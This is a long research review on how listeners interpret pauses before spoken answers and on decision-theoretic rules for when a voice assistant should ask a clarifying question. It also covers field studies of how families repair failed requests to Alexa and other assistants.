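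The analysis focused on two brain responses. The N400 is a dip in voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every word produces one, but the dip is larger when the word fits its context badly, as "gravel" does in "She sweetened her tea with gravel". The late positivity is a rise in voltage that comes somewhat later, in this case mainly at the front of the head. Researchers link it to various kinds of extra processing, and earlier studies had found it when people read statements that clashed with their moral values.

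After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes" because listeners had expected a yes. After the long gap, the difference disappeared, so a second of silence let listeners process "no" about as easily as "yes". The researchers had thought that a late "yes" might become the surprising answer, but it didn't. Statistical support for the effect of the gap is moderate. The effect was significant between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the answer began, a window the researchers had chosen in advance, but not over the full first second.

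The late positivity followed every "no", fast or slow, so a delay removed the surprise of the refusal but not whatever else made it harder to take in. Bögels and colleagues think the positivity reflected the social consequences of being turned down. They acknowledge that it could instead reflect word frequency, because "ja" (yes) is at least five times as common as "nee" (no) in the recordings. The refusals in the study were also unusually blunt, with no "well" and no reason given, so listeners may have found them rude.

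Having an assistant pause before refusing, to make the refusal less of a shock, would not be worthwhile. The pause would not reduce the late positivity, and it would leave the user wondering whether the device had heard. Kendrick and Torreira also found that people don't usually wait long before refusing.

Only one participant reported noticing anything about the timing of the answers. Developers should therefore be wary of asking users whether a delay bothers them, since people can adjust their expectations in response to a silence without realizing they noticed it.

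### Knowing the reason in advance

If the late positivity came from listeners wondering why the other person had said no, giving them the reason beforehand should remove it. Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2019), in *Conversational expectations get revised as response latencies unfold*, tested this with the same recordings. Before each recording, 32 new listeners saw a cartoon of the two speakers with speech and thought balloons. Before the question about a visit next week, for example, a balloon might read, "Next week, I am busy with my new job". The cartoons always strongly suggested the answer that followed, as a separate group of 43 people confirmed.

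This time "no" produced only a non-significant trend towards a positivity, which came earlier than before. The reason may have removed the original effect, in which case the trend may reflect some minor difference between the two words. Or part of the effect may have survived because a bare "no" sounds rude even to someone who knows the reason. The results fit both explanations, so they give only slight support to the idea that a reason makes a refusal easier to take.

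Giving the reason first would also delay the refusal. In "I can only see half the label, so I can't say", the refusal begins after seven words, or 2.8 seconds at 150 words a minute. This delay is probably acceptable only when the reason is this short and specific.

The follow-up also measured brain activity during the silence. Listeners who expected a yes and listeners who expected a no heard the same question and the same one-second silence, but their brain responses differed from about 400 milliseconds into the gap. Bögels and colleagues take this to mean that people expect a yes to come almost as soon as the usual 300 milliseconds have passed, and a no to come later. Again, the difference was significant only in a time window chosen beforehand. If the interpretation is right, someone who asks an assistant for a simple timer and gets a reply after 900 milliseconds has been expecting the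 "yes" for more than half of that time.

### Faces, and differences between listeners

People in the same room can also judge from a face what answer is coming. Kendrick and Holler's recordings couldn't establish that an averted gaze alone changes what the questioner expects. In *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, Emmendorfer and Holler (2025) used animated characters to control the facial expressions. Their 77 Dutch viewers looked over one character's shoulder as she asked a question and saw the other character's expression. The clip ended before the answer, which viewers then predicted on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 6 (definitely no).

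Viewers' ratings averaged 3.1 for a straight gaze. The average fell to 1.2 for a smile, meaning viewers were almost certain of a yes, and rose to 3.9 for looking downwards, 4.3 for a frown and 5.3 for a wrinkled nose. Viewers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire interpreted frowns more negatively and raised eyebrows more positively.

Human actors voiced the characters, and the topics were things like parties and lecture notes, so viewers were judging fictional people rather than an assistant. Still, an animated face was enough to prompt the inference. If an assistant has a face on a screen, or a movable body that suggests one, an idle animation in which it looks down during processing could lead the user to expect a refusal before the model has generated a word.

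Neo and colleagues compared how different listeners responded to their early and late "sure". They recruited extra students with high or low scores on a questionnaire about traits associated with autism, such as rigidity and difficulty with the social side of language. The late "sure" generally produced a larger P3, a brain response linked to attention, but the increase was smaller in students with more of these traits (a correlation of −0.29). Those students still lowered their ratings for the late "sure" as much as everyone else did.

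The brain measure was not very reliable because it was based on about ten trials for each gap. The participants were also students selected by questionnaire, not by autism diagnosis. Still, the ratings are a reason not to assume that listeners who are less attuned to conversational timing won't mind a slow assistant.

### Sounding unsure of a fact

When the question is a factual one, such as "Can I take two more of these?", a delay before the answer can suggest uncertainty rather than reluctance. People take longer to answer when they are less sure that they know. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) showed that listeners treat a delay, an "uh" or a rising pitch as a sign of low confidence. In their summary of the evidence on delay, Bögels and colleagues add that people also pause longer before lying, and that listeners who are trying to spot lies use the pause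 as a cue.

Pauses, hesitation and tone are useful cues between people because they reflect what the speaker knows. An assistant's delay depends on its computation, and in a chained system it is about the same for right and wrong answers. A listener who hears the delay as doubt therefore learns nothing about whether the answer is right.

In a system that sends hard questions to a second model, as GPT-Live does, the length of a pause could mislead listeners. The voice model might answer a question about pills by itself after 300 milliseconds. On another occasion it might wait four seconds for the backend to look up the dose. By the standards of human conversation, the quick answer sounds surer, although the slow one is more likely to be right. This follows from the system's design and from how people judge each other, but establishing how often users make the mistake would take an experiment.

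A developer could also give a synthetic voice an "um" or a rising pitch when the model is uncertain. This might help because a spoken "probably" is easy to miss, and a hesitant tone can last the whole sentence. But the experiments used human voices, so they don't establish that people interpret a synthetic "um" the same way. Roberts and colleagues also found that pitch was a weak cue to reluctance, which gives some reason to doubt that tone alone would convey a warning about a medicine.

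An "um" may mark an answer as doubtful, but it doesn't tell the listener what to check. "Probably, if your last dose was over six hours ago" tells them to check when they took it. The condition matters more than the tone, so a hesitant answer that omits it is worse than a cheerful, fluent one that includes it. Tone might help most as a backup, for listeners who miss the word "probably" and would otherwise hear a plain yes.

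Developers can also play an "um" to cover a processing delay, which conflicts with using it as a hedge. If the assistant does this before well-supported answers, listeners may trust those answers too little, or they may learn to ignore the "um" and miss it when it is meant to signal uncertainty.

### Whether people excuse a delay

A user who knows that software causes the delay might not hear it as reluctance or doubt. Listeners make a similar allowance for people who have an obvious excuse for pausing. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution*, Matzinger, Pleyer and Żywiczyński (2023) asked 100 Polish speakers to judge short staged conversations in which the answer came after 0.2 or 1.2 seconds. The people answering were either native speakers of Polish or Chinese learners with a distinct accent.

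Listeners rated native speakers as less willing when they took longer to agree to a request, but pauses did not affect the ratings of language learners. In the University of Vienna's *Can you make me a coffee?* (2023), Matzinger explains that listeners seem to allow for how hard the speaker finds it to answer in a foreign language.

But listeners didn't make the same allowance for questions of fact, such as which vegetable was the first to be grown in space. After a long pause, they rated both groups as less knowledgeable and less confident. This is rather odd, because speaking a foreign language slows down factual answers too. Matzinger and colleagues suggest that requests may engage listeners more because they bear directly on whether the other person will cooperate.

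If people treat assistants as these listeners treated the learners, they will forgive a delay before "Sure, timer set" but still trust a slow answer about a dose less than a fast one. That would be unsafe if it led them to prefer a fast guess. The comparison is loose, however, because a learner's accent constantly shows listeners why the learner might pause, while nothing in a fluent synthetic voice explains the delay. As assistants come to sound more like native speakers, users might judge their pauses more as they judge a native speaker's.

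Telephone delay is closer to a machine's delay in one respect, because the person at the other end isn't hesitating. Neo and colleagues cite experiments by Uhrig and others in which longer transmission delays lowered people's ratings of a call's quality and changed brain activity in ways that Uhrig's group linked to attention, and suggest that listeners may process technical and natural gaps alike. The ratings alone don't show this, since a caller can dislike a bad line without thinking that the other person is unwilling. A blog post from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics similarly conjectures that connection delays may spoil video calls by leading people to expect negative replies, but offers no test of this.

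There is decent evidence that listeners can discount reluctance as the reason for a delay when they know of another cause, and some evidence that they find it harder to discount doubt. Neither finding comes from studies of people talking to an assistant.

### Filling the wait

Studies of conversational agents have mostly tested whether fillers make a wait easier to bear. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compared spoken conversational fillers, loading icons and sounds, and no filler at delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds. The spoken fillers significantly improved people's ratings of the response time at both delays, and 35 of 54 participants ranked them first. Loading icons and sounds produced no significant improvement.

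With the spoken fillers, average ratings of the agent's competence, of how engaging it was and of whether people wanted to talk to it again also rose slightly, but none of the increases was significant. With 54 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, users seem able to feel better about a wait without thinking better of the agent. The delays were also several times as long as those in the experiments on "sure", so the result has little bearing on whether a gap of 900 milliseconds sounds reluctant.

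*Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared behavioural fillers with symbolic ones, using agents in virtual reality. The type of filler made no significant difference to how expected the response time felt. However, when the agent began to respond, participants were looking at its face more after behavioural fillers than in any other condition, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the response came more naturally. The agent's movement may only have caught their eye, and earbuds and plain speakers have no face to look at.

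When an assistant has only audio, what the user hears during a pause probably matters. Kohtz and Niebuhr put silence, breathing or café noise into the pause before a "yes", and the choice changed how willing the person sounded. They tested human speech, and a breath from a smart speaker might strike users as silly or unsettling. But the result suggests that developers shouldn't treat all 900-millisecond pauses as equivalent.

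A filler such as "Let me check the label" takes two seconds to say at an ordinary pace. If the answer would have been ready after 900 milliseconds, the filler makes the wearer wait 1.1 seconds longer than silence would, unless the system cuts it short. Before a four-second lookup, the same words add no delay and let the wearer know that the assistant heard the question. Developers' guides recommend such preambles, and the possible delay is a reason to use them only when the wait is likely to outlast them. A short "mm" fits into a brief gap but can be mistaken for a yes.

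### What short, overheard clips leave out

In the experiments on human answers, participants judged other people's conversations, so they had made no request themselves and had nothing at stake. Bögels and colleagues expect the effects to be stronger when the answer is addressed to the listener, which seems reasonable for an invitation. With an assistant, the effects could be stronger or weaker, because the user cares more about the answer than an observer does but also knows more about why it is late.

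It is also hard to convey the history between speakers in a ten-second clip, and that history can affect how listeners interpret a pause. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* reports this difference as its main finding. People who have owned a kitchen speaker for three years aren't its friends, but they know how long it usually takes to respond, so they may notice only unusual delays.

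The purpose of a conversation also affects how listeners judge its pauses. In *Hearing-loss related variations in turn-taking time affect how conversations are perceived* (2025), listeners found conversations less natural and harder to follow when the turns had the slower timing of people with hearing loss talking in noise. The speakers were racing to find differences between pictures, and the researchers note that silence might have come across better in a serious or personal conversation. Someone setting a timer probably wants a fast reply, while someone asking whether a symptom is dangerous might find an instant answer glib. The ratings in that study depended mostly on the typical length of the gaps and little on how much they varied, so for quick tasks a developer may gain more by shortening delays than by making them more consistent.

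Finally, participants in a listening experiment can only mark a scale, but a user can respond to a pause by speaking again. In a phone call that Bögels and colleagues quote, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday "by any chance", waits 1.86 seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." If the wearer of the glasses asks about two more pills, hears nothing for most of a second and adds "or just one?", a chained assistant may be starting its answer to the first question just as the second one arrives, so a "yes" could be an answer to either.

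## Decision models of when a spoken question is worth asking

A clarifying question always takes a few seconds of the user's time but only sometimes prevents a mistake. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple rule for weighing the delay against the benefit, and most published models of when an assistant should ask build on it.

### When asking beats guessing

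Suppose a kitchen speaker picks up a request that could mean two things. Let p be the chance that its best interpretation is right, and L the loss if it acts on a wrong one. If it acts at once, the expected loss is (1 − p)L, the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. If it asks first, the user pays the cost of the question, c, whatever the answer turns out to be. The assistant then has a chance q of being right, so the expected loss is c + (1 − q)L. Asking is better when this second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

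(q − p)L > c

L and c must be in the same unit, and seconds of the user's time work for everyday requests. Suppose p = 0.8, q = 0.95 and c = 5 seconds, about the delay that "When did you last take some?" added in the pill example. Asking is then worthwhile only if 0.15L exceeds 5, which means a mistake must lose the user more than about 33 seconds. A wrong song loses perhaps ten seconds, because the user says "stop" and repeats the title, so the speaker should play its best guess. Money sent to the wrong Anna can take hours to recover and may never come back, so the assistant should ask.

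The assistant is 80 percent sure about both the song and the payment, so if it asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, it would have to treat them alike. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such fixed levels with a rule that weighs the benefit of a question against the user's effort. Across four tasks, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

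The burden of a question, c, also depends on when the assistant asks it. If the wearer of the glasses is crossing a road, c might rise to 15 seconds, which would raise the threshold to 100 seconds. The payment is still well above that threshold, but it would be better to wait until the wearer reaches the pavement to ask.

### Misheard answers

In speech, q is below 1 because the assistant can mishear the user's answer. If q were 1, the threshold in the first example would be 25 seconds instead of 33. In a noisy kitchen where q is 0.85, it would be 100 seconds, the same as on the road.

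A clarifying question is useless when noise makes the assistant too likely to mishear the answer. Suppose a smart speaker is 80 percent sure that the user asked for a timer of fifteen minutes rather than fifty, but would hear the answer to a question correctly only 70 percent of the time. If it hears "fifteen", it sets fifteen. If it hears "fifty", fifteen is still more likely, at 63 percent, because the initial estimate outweighs the noisy answer. The question therefore wastes five seconds without changing what the speaker does. A simpler system that always acted on the answer it heard would be right 70 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if it never asked.

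This arithmetic treats the two mishearings as independent, which is optimistic because whatever made "fifteen" unclear the first time will probably make it unclear again. Asking "One five, or five zero?" should get an answer that is harder to mishear.

### Acting first and letting the user correct

The assistant can also say "Fifty minutes, starting now" and let the user correct it. If a correction takes six seconds and the assistant is wrong a fifth of the time, this adds an average of 1.2 seconds per request, while asking every time would add five seconds.

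*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that decides whether to ask a clarifying question. A language model lists possible intentions behind a request, simulates the user's answer to a candidate question, and scores the action that would follow. REVOIR asks only if the simulated benefit, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the benefit of acting immediately. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer to an ambiguous factual question, REVOIR asked fewer questions and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell, while the other methods in that comparison all asked more questions.

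In a second test, on cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Speech would need much steeper penalties on message length than REVOIR's main experiments on factual questions used. Those experiments did not penalize assistant messages of up to 100 words, and 100 words would take 40 seconds to say. Acting before asking works only if the user notices any mistake and can undo it. A user who has left the kitchen won't hear a mistaken "fifty minutes", and a bank may not reverse a payment. These limits are a reason to grade confirmations by risk.

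### Doing nothing, asking or acting

An assistant that offers help unprompted has to decide whether the user wants any. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes how LookOut, a Microsoft program, made this decision by reading a user's email and estimating the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) still cites those principles in its account of when a question is worth asking.

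Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The program should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above the point where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but a user who wants the action would rather have it without a question first. Adding asking as a third option therefore produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted action does more harm and the threshold for acting rises.

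LookOut could ask its questions aloud through an animated character. It waited longer for a reply if it heard "hmm" or "uh". If no reply came, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### When to refuse

Horvitz did not discuss refusal, but a rule for it has the same form. Let h be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm if the assistant complies with a harmful one, and B the benefit lost by declining a harmless one. Complying risks an expected harm of hH, and refusing gives up an expected benefit of (1 − h)B. The assistant should refuse when:

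hH > (1 − h)B

About a 0.1 percent chance of harm is enough to justify refusing if the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, but the chance has to exceed 50 percent if harm and benefit are equal.

Suppose a voice tells a smart speaker to unlock the front door, and there is a 1 percent chance that it belongs to an intruder calling through a window. Let B be the benefit of unlocking the door for a resident, which is small because a resident can use a key. A burglary might do 1,000 times as much harm. The expected harm is then 10B and the expected benefit is 0.99B, so the speaker should refuse.

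The assistant could ask why the person wants the door open, but an intruder can say "I'm bringing in the shopping" as easily as a resident can. If 98 percent of residents and 90 percent of intruders give a plausible reason, hearing such a reason lowers h, the probability that the person is an intruder, only from 1 percent to 0.92 percent. The assistant would still refuse, so a resident would have had to explain themselves without getting the door opened.

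A PIN is more reliable evidence. If 95 percent of residents and 1 percent of intruders can give the right one, hearing it lowers h to about 0.01 percent, and the smart speaker should unlock the door. But people nearby can overhear the PIN, and once one intruder in ten knows it, hearing the right PIN no longer justifies unlocking the door.

A question about purpose helps only if the assistant has reason to believe the answer and the answer could change what it does. "When did you last take some?" usually meets both conditions, because the wearer has good reason to be truthful and the answer could change the assistant's response from yes to no. If the developer has forbidden all advice on doses, the assistant should not ask, because it would get the wearer to reveal something private and then refuse regardless of the answer.

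A clarifying question is also worth asking only if the assistant can use the answer. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They argue that a model should ask which film the user means if it can answer for both, answer if it can do so for only one, and abstain if it can answer for neither. Answering for the only film the model knows seems risky if the user meant the other, but naming the film in the answer ("In the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway") takes about a second and a half and lets the user hear which film the model assumed.

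CircleClar has a model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and check whether that question leads back to the same answer. Using the number of answers that pass this check to decide whether to answer, ask or abstain usually led to better choices than prompting the model to decide. A wrong answer can still pass if the model consistently repeats the same factual error.

### Amazon's model for Alexa

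In an Amazon study, *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021) examined real household requests that a commercial assistant's software had flagged as ambiguous. They judged that only about 23 percent of the 30.4 million requests in their test set called for a question. For the rest, the assistant's best guess had satisfied the user.

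| Reason for the flag | Example | Share that called for a question |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding transcripts | "thirteen" or "thirty minutes" | 17% |
| Two likely intentions | "Turn on off" | 11% |
| Two interpretations with similar scores | "Get me a ride" (Uber or Lyft) | 27% |
| Background noise | "Turn on the lig…" | 21% |
| Request cut off | "Turn on the" | 61% |

Earlier systems mostly asked a question when a confidence score crossed a threshold. Kim and colleagues explain that this worked badly in a system of many separately trained components. A second-best guess might indicate real doubt at a score of 30 percent in one component but only at 80 percent in another, and an update to either could shift its scores. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to make one overall decision about whether to ask, based on the competing interpretations, the noise level and whether the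 user had just repeated a request.

The researchers measured performance with an F1 score, which penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Always asking scored about 37 out of 100, and the best network improved on that by 81 percent, which works out at about 67. The gains they report for each kind of ambiguity can't be right as printed, because the gain for cut-off requests would put the score well above 100.

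The labels came from another Amazon model, which used the user's next words to classify whether a response had satisfied them. If the response hadn't, the ambiguous request was labeled as one where the assistant should have asked. These labels estimate how often the best guess fails (1 − p in the rule), but they assume that a question would have prevented every failure, and they give a wrong song the same weight as a wrong purchase. The network therefore learned where mistakes were likely, which is only part of deciding when to ask.

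### Whether people follow the rule

People seem to weigh uncertainty and cost together, at least roughly. In the first experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The customer's taste was either fairly predictable or unknown, and the bar had either four or eight drinks.

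With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know the customer's taste. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but they listed every drink more often when they were unsure. The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much a person can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Here it is either the chance of guessing the wrong taste or the penalty for reciting the whole list, whichever is smaller. With their fitted values, expected regret was 0.32 when the list was long and the taste unknown, and between 0.11 and 0.17 in the other three conditions.

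Expected regret matches the left side of the asking rule with q set to 1, so it doesn't account for misheard answers. It does account for the time spent reciting a long list. If a smart speaker has eight films to offer, asking "Comedy or thriller?" may save more time than it takes.

In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was some uncertainty, such as two cabinets instead of one, but greater uncertainty, such as three cabinets, did not raise them further, which is the pattern a threshold would produce. Higher stakes, such as breaking down a door with a sledgehammer instead of opening a cabinet, added only about 4.5 points.

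That effect is small partly because it is averaged over cases with no uncertainty, where stakes shouldn't matter. Participants were also moving sliders for imaginary situations, so asking took no time and a broken door had no consequences for them. The researchers varied how serious mistakes would be but not the burden of asking, so the results can't show whether people ask less when that burden is greater.

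### Whether language models ask at the right time

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models often identified a question as ambiguous when told to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly in ordinary use. Giving the models retrieved documents made clarifying questions even rarer, which is a concern for voice assistants that look things up before replying. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification once its reasoning effort was set above low.

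*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations instead of single decisions. Its benchmark, RegretBench, gives a model an ambiguous request with a hidden intention and lets it ask a simulated user up to five questions. The model earns 1 point for finding the right intention and loses points for the length of its messages and for faults such as asking questions that cannot separate the possible meanings. Its regret is the gap between its score and that of a reference planner, which chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of meanings and deductions.

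Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both found the right intention just over 79 percent of the time, but Scout averaged 2.1 questions and scored 0.44, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 questions and scored 0.66. Even the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved a little under half of the planner's gain over the best immediate guess, which the planner got by asking well. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models with similar accuracy can ask very different numbers of questions.

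RegretBench also covers less informative answers, the written counterpart of a low q. When simulated users contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions per conversation, up from about 1.1. Its success rate still fell from 71 to 67 percent, and its score from 0.57 to 0.40. Results would probably be worse in spoken conversations, because RegretBench's score includes no penalty for the user's replies. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may call for more confirmation than their scoring rewards.

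The clearest test of whether models ask questions when they are uncertain is a picture game in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026). A model was given three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one, such as "Bottom left is bright pink." It had to pick the right grid, or ask if it was uncertain. The task is similar to that of an assistant in camera glasses when the wearer says "the blue one".

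GPT-5-mini asked in 13 percent of rounds, but in only 6 percent of the easiest ones. When it didn't have the option to ask, it was right in 91 percent of all rounds but only 71 percent of those that later prompted questions, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked in about a quarter of rounds, regardless of difficulty. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B hardly ever asked, although it was right only about half the time.

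One of the researchers then answered all 116 of the larger Qwen model's questions. Only 42 percent of the questions were relevant to the task, and many asked which grid the speaker meant. After the answers, the model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 78 percent to 74 percent, a difference of about four rounds, though its confidence rose slightly. Since q was no higher than p, the questions weren't worth asking under the rule, however little effort they took.

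### Objections to using the rule

The harm from a mistake and the burden of asking are both hard to measure. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a long answer wastes time while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible, and that there is no obvious common unit for the two. Measuring liver damage in seconds, for example, would be absurd. The rule can still settle cases far from the threshold, because any sensible conversion puts the harm of playing a wrong song well below 33 seconds and that of an overdose far above. It is less helpful for deciding whether to ask before texting a colleague or changing the heating overnight. The burden of asking is uncertain too, since the user may have to answer a private question in front of other people. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the thresholds directly, which avoids assigning a value to each outcome but requires them to choose a number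 they may never have thought about.

The confidence that goes into the rule may also be wrong. Ali and colleagues ran each model five times per round and measured confidence as the share of answers that matched. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 88 percent confidence but was right 53 percent of the time. If an assistant used 0.88 for p, with q at 0.95 and a five-second question, it would ask only when a mistake would waste more than 71 seconds. With the true figure of 0.53, the threshold would be 12 seconds, so the assistant would guess when it should ask if a mistake would waste between 12 and 71 seconds. Developers can reduce this error by checking confidence scores against real outcomes, but they need to test with the accents, rooms and background noise their users have.

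A third objection is that the rule considers each question separately, although annoyance accumulates. Kim and colleagues warn against asking too many questions but did not measure how much the questions bothered people. If c started at 5 seconds and rose by 2 with each question in an evening, it would reach 15 seconds by the sixth, the same as for a question on the road. Frequent questions could also lower q if users start saying "yes" to confirmations without listening. Measuring how quickly c rises or q falls would require experiments on users' reactions.

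Repetition can also favour asking, if the assistant remembers the answer. Someone who says "Uber" in reply to "Uber or Lyft?" probably wants the same service next time. If that answer serves for ten rides, the five-second question takes up half a second per ride, and with the original p and q, asking is worthwhile whenever booking the wrong service is worse than losing about three seconds.

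## Shipped voice assistants observed in everyday use

The rule for asking accounts only for the few seconds a question takes from one user. In a home, other people may also have to stop talking so the device can hear the answer, and the assistant's wording can determine whether the user's next attempt works. Recordings of people using commercial assistants contain many examples of both.

Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, put an Amazon Echo in each of five homes for a month. Whenever a separate recorder detected the word "Alexa", it saved the minute before and at least the minute after. It collected more than six hours of audio, containing over 880 requests.

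At one family's Mother's Day dinner, the mother told Alexa to "set us a family quiz". After 2.5 seconds, Alexa replied that it couldn't find the answer to the question it had heard. One child tried "set a family quiz" and got a similar reply. The other child added "please", and Alexa said it hadn't been able to understand the question. The father tried "family quiz", then "enable family quiz". Alexa asked whether they wanted to enable Neil Family Quiz, and the mother shouted "Yes!" The family had made five attempts and spent 8.5 seconds waiting for four replies.

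The problem was probably the word "set", which Porcheron and colleagues think the Echo didn't recognise as a command to open a game. Alexa's apologies didn't indicate this. In them, Alexa called the instruction a question, and the first two implied that it had understood but had no answer, so the family kept using "set" for three attempts. Alexa's final question helped much more, because it named the game Alexa had found and the family only had to say yes.

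Earlier in the meal, Alexa was silent for about five seconds after each of two requests for a music game, and each time a child remarked that "she" didn't like that. This may have been a joke, but it treats the silence as unwillingness, as listeners did with a late "sure". Nobody made such a remark about replies that took about two seconds, although people normally answer much faster. The family had owned the Echo for about a week and seem to have learned to allow for its usual delay. They may still have found these replies reluctant without saying so, which a recording wouldn't show.

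People at the table often went quiet when somebody said "Alexa" and stayed quiet until the reply. A five-second question at a table of four therefore takes up 20 seconds of their combined time, while the rule would count five seconds for a single user.

### After "Sorry, I don't know that one"

Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, counted how often families repeated a failed request, reworded it, said it louder or gave up. They lent Echo Dots to German families with children for five weeks in early 2020 and analysed the logs from nine of the families. The logs contained the audio of each request, Alexa's transcript and its reply.

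The families made an average of 519 requests each. For every 100 requests, there were about 11 episodes in which something went wrong and the family gave up, and only two in which they fixed the problem. They usually gave up at once. The averages for adults and children add up to about 46 failures per family that nobody tried to repair, out of roughly 56 abandoned episodes. (The article also gives a much lower rate of unrepaired failures, which doesn't fit these counts.)

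When people tried again, they mostly changed the words. Families averaged about 51 rewordings, 21 exact repetitions and 8 changes in volume or pronunciation. Repetition fell by about half between the first and second parts of the study, presumably because people found that it rarely worked. The other tactics showed no clear change over time, and children's choices did not differ significantly from adults'.

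The count for louder or clearer speech is probably too low, because people adjust their voices before anything goes wrong. In Cohn and Zellou's laboratory experiment with 53 people, *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, participants spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa than to a person.

Families who abandoned more requests were less satisfied with Alexa at the end of the study, while the number of requests they repaired had no measurable relationship to satisfaction. Giving up may have made families less satisfied, or families who already disliked the device may have given up sooner. With nine families and no comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations. The logs also leave out questions that people thought of but decided not to ask.

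### Clues in a wrong answer

Alexa's transcripts let the researchers see mistakes that were hidden from the users. One man asked for the member countries of the WHO, but Alexa misheard the abbreviation and said it didn't know anything about that. When he asked what the WHO was, Alexa described Browser Helper Objects, add-ons for an old web browser. He then tried the full name, at first wrongly saying "World Human Organisation", and gave up after nine requests.

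The answer about browsers was useless, but unlike the apology, it may have shown him that the letters were the problem. Mavrina and colleagues connect this to a 2020 study of Google Home by Cho and Rader. In that study, the most common response to a failed request was a version of "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that yet", which gave users the fewest clues. Unrelated answers sometimes gave them more.

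A wrong answer helps users work out what the assistant misheard only if they can tell that it's wrong. Someone asking about the World Health Organization will notice an answer about browser add-ons, but someone asking about a fifteen-milligram tablet may not notice an answer about a fifty-milligram one. It is safer for the assistant to say what it heard. "I heard B-H-O. Which organisation do you mean?" takes about as long to say as the apology.

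Phone assistants can show their transcript on a screen, but users still make repeated attempts. For *Do Animals Have Accents?* (2017), Porcheron, Fischer and Sharples filmed three groups of four friends in a café. The friends spoke to their phone assistants 123 times in 40 episodes, about three times per episode. The researchers had asked them to use the assistants when an opportunity arose, so the friends may have persisted longer than they otherwise would.

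Family members also repair each other's requests. In the German study, a boy asked Alexa what he could do with his mother and sister, and got no reply. A woman, presumably his mother, asked for "events" in their city "today", and Alexa wasn't sure how to respond. She asked what was happening there today, and Alexa defined the word "today". She finally got recommendations when she asked for "events" and named the city. Alexa had transcribed the boy's question correctly, so it could have asked him, "At home, or out somewhere?"

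In a 2019 study of families new to the Echo Dot, Beneteau and colleagues found that family members helped each other by giving instructions and steering the exchange back to its topic. All ten families had communication breakdowns with the device, according to *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills*, one researcher's account for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center.

Young children may need the help most, because they don't know when to stop trying. The University of Washington reported on preschoolers whose voice-controlled game sometimes failed to respond. The children kept trying until an adult said the game was broken. Hiniker, one of the researchers, suggested that a device could use the part of a request it understood. If it recognized only part of "Wheels on the Bus", it could ask, "The wheels on what?"

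### When the user says "huh?"

Sometimes users don't catch what the assistant said. Galbraith (2024), in *An analysis of dialogue repair in virtual assistants*, tested how Google Assistant and Siri handled this in English and Spanish. He made requests with a detail missing, such as "Set an alarm", so that the assistant would ask for it ("For what time?"). He then said "huh?", or "¿eh?" in Spanish, and said it again after the assistant's next reply. A person would normally respond to "huh?" by repeating or rephrasing the question.

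Google Assistant gave up on the request in 36 of its 40 replies. Giving up could mean cancelling the request, saying it couldn't help or, as Galbraith (2023) explains in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Voice Assistants*, staying silent. Siri gave up only twice and asked for the missing detail again in 17 of its 40 replies. Most of its other replies suggested an app or gave instructions for using the assistant. A user who missed a clarifying question from Google Assistant would usually have had to start the request again, and the asking rule doesn't account for that extra effort.

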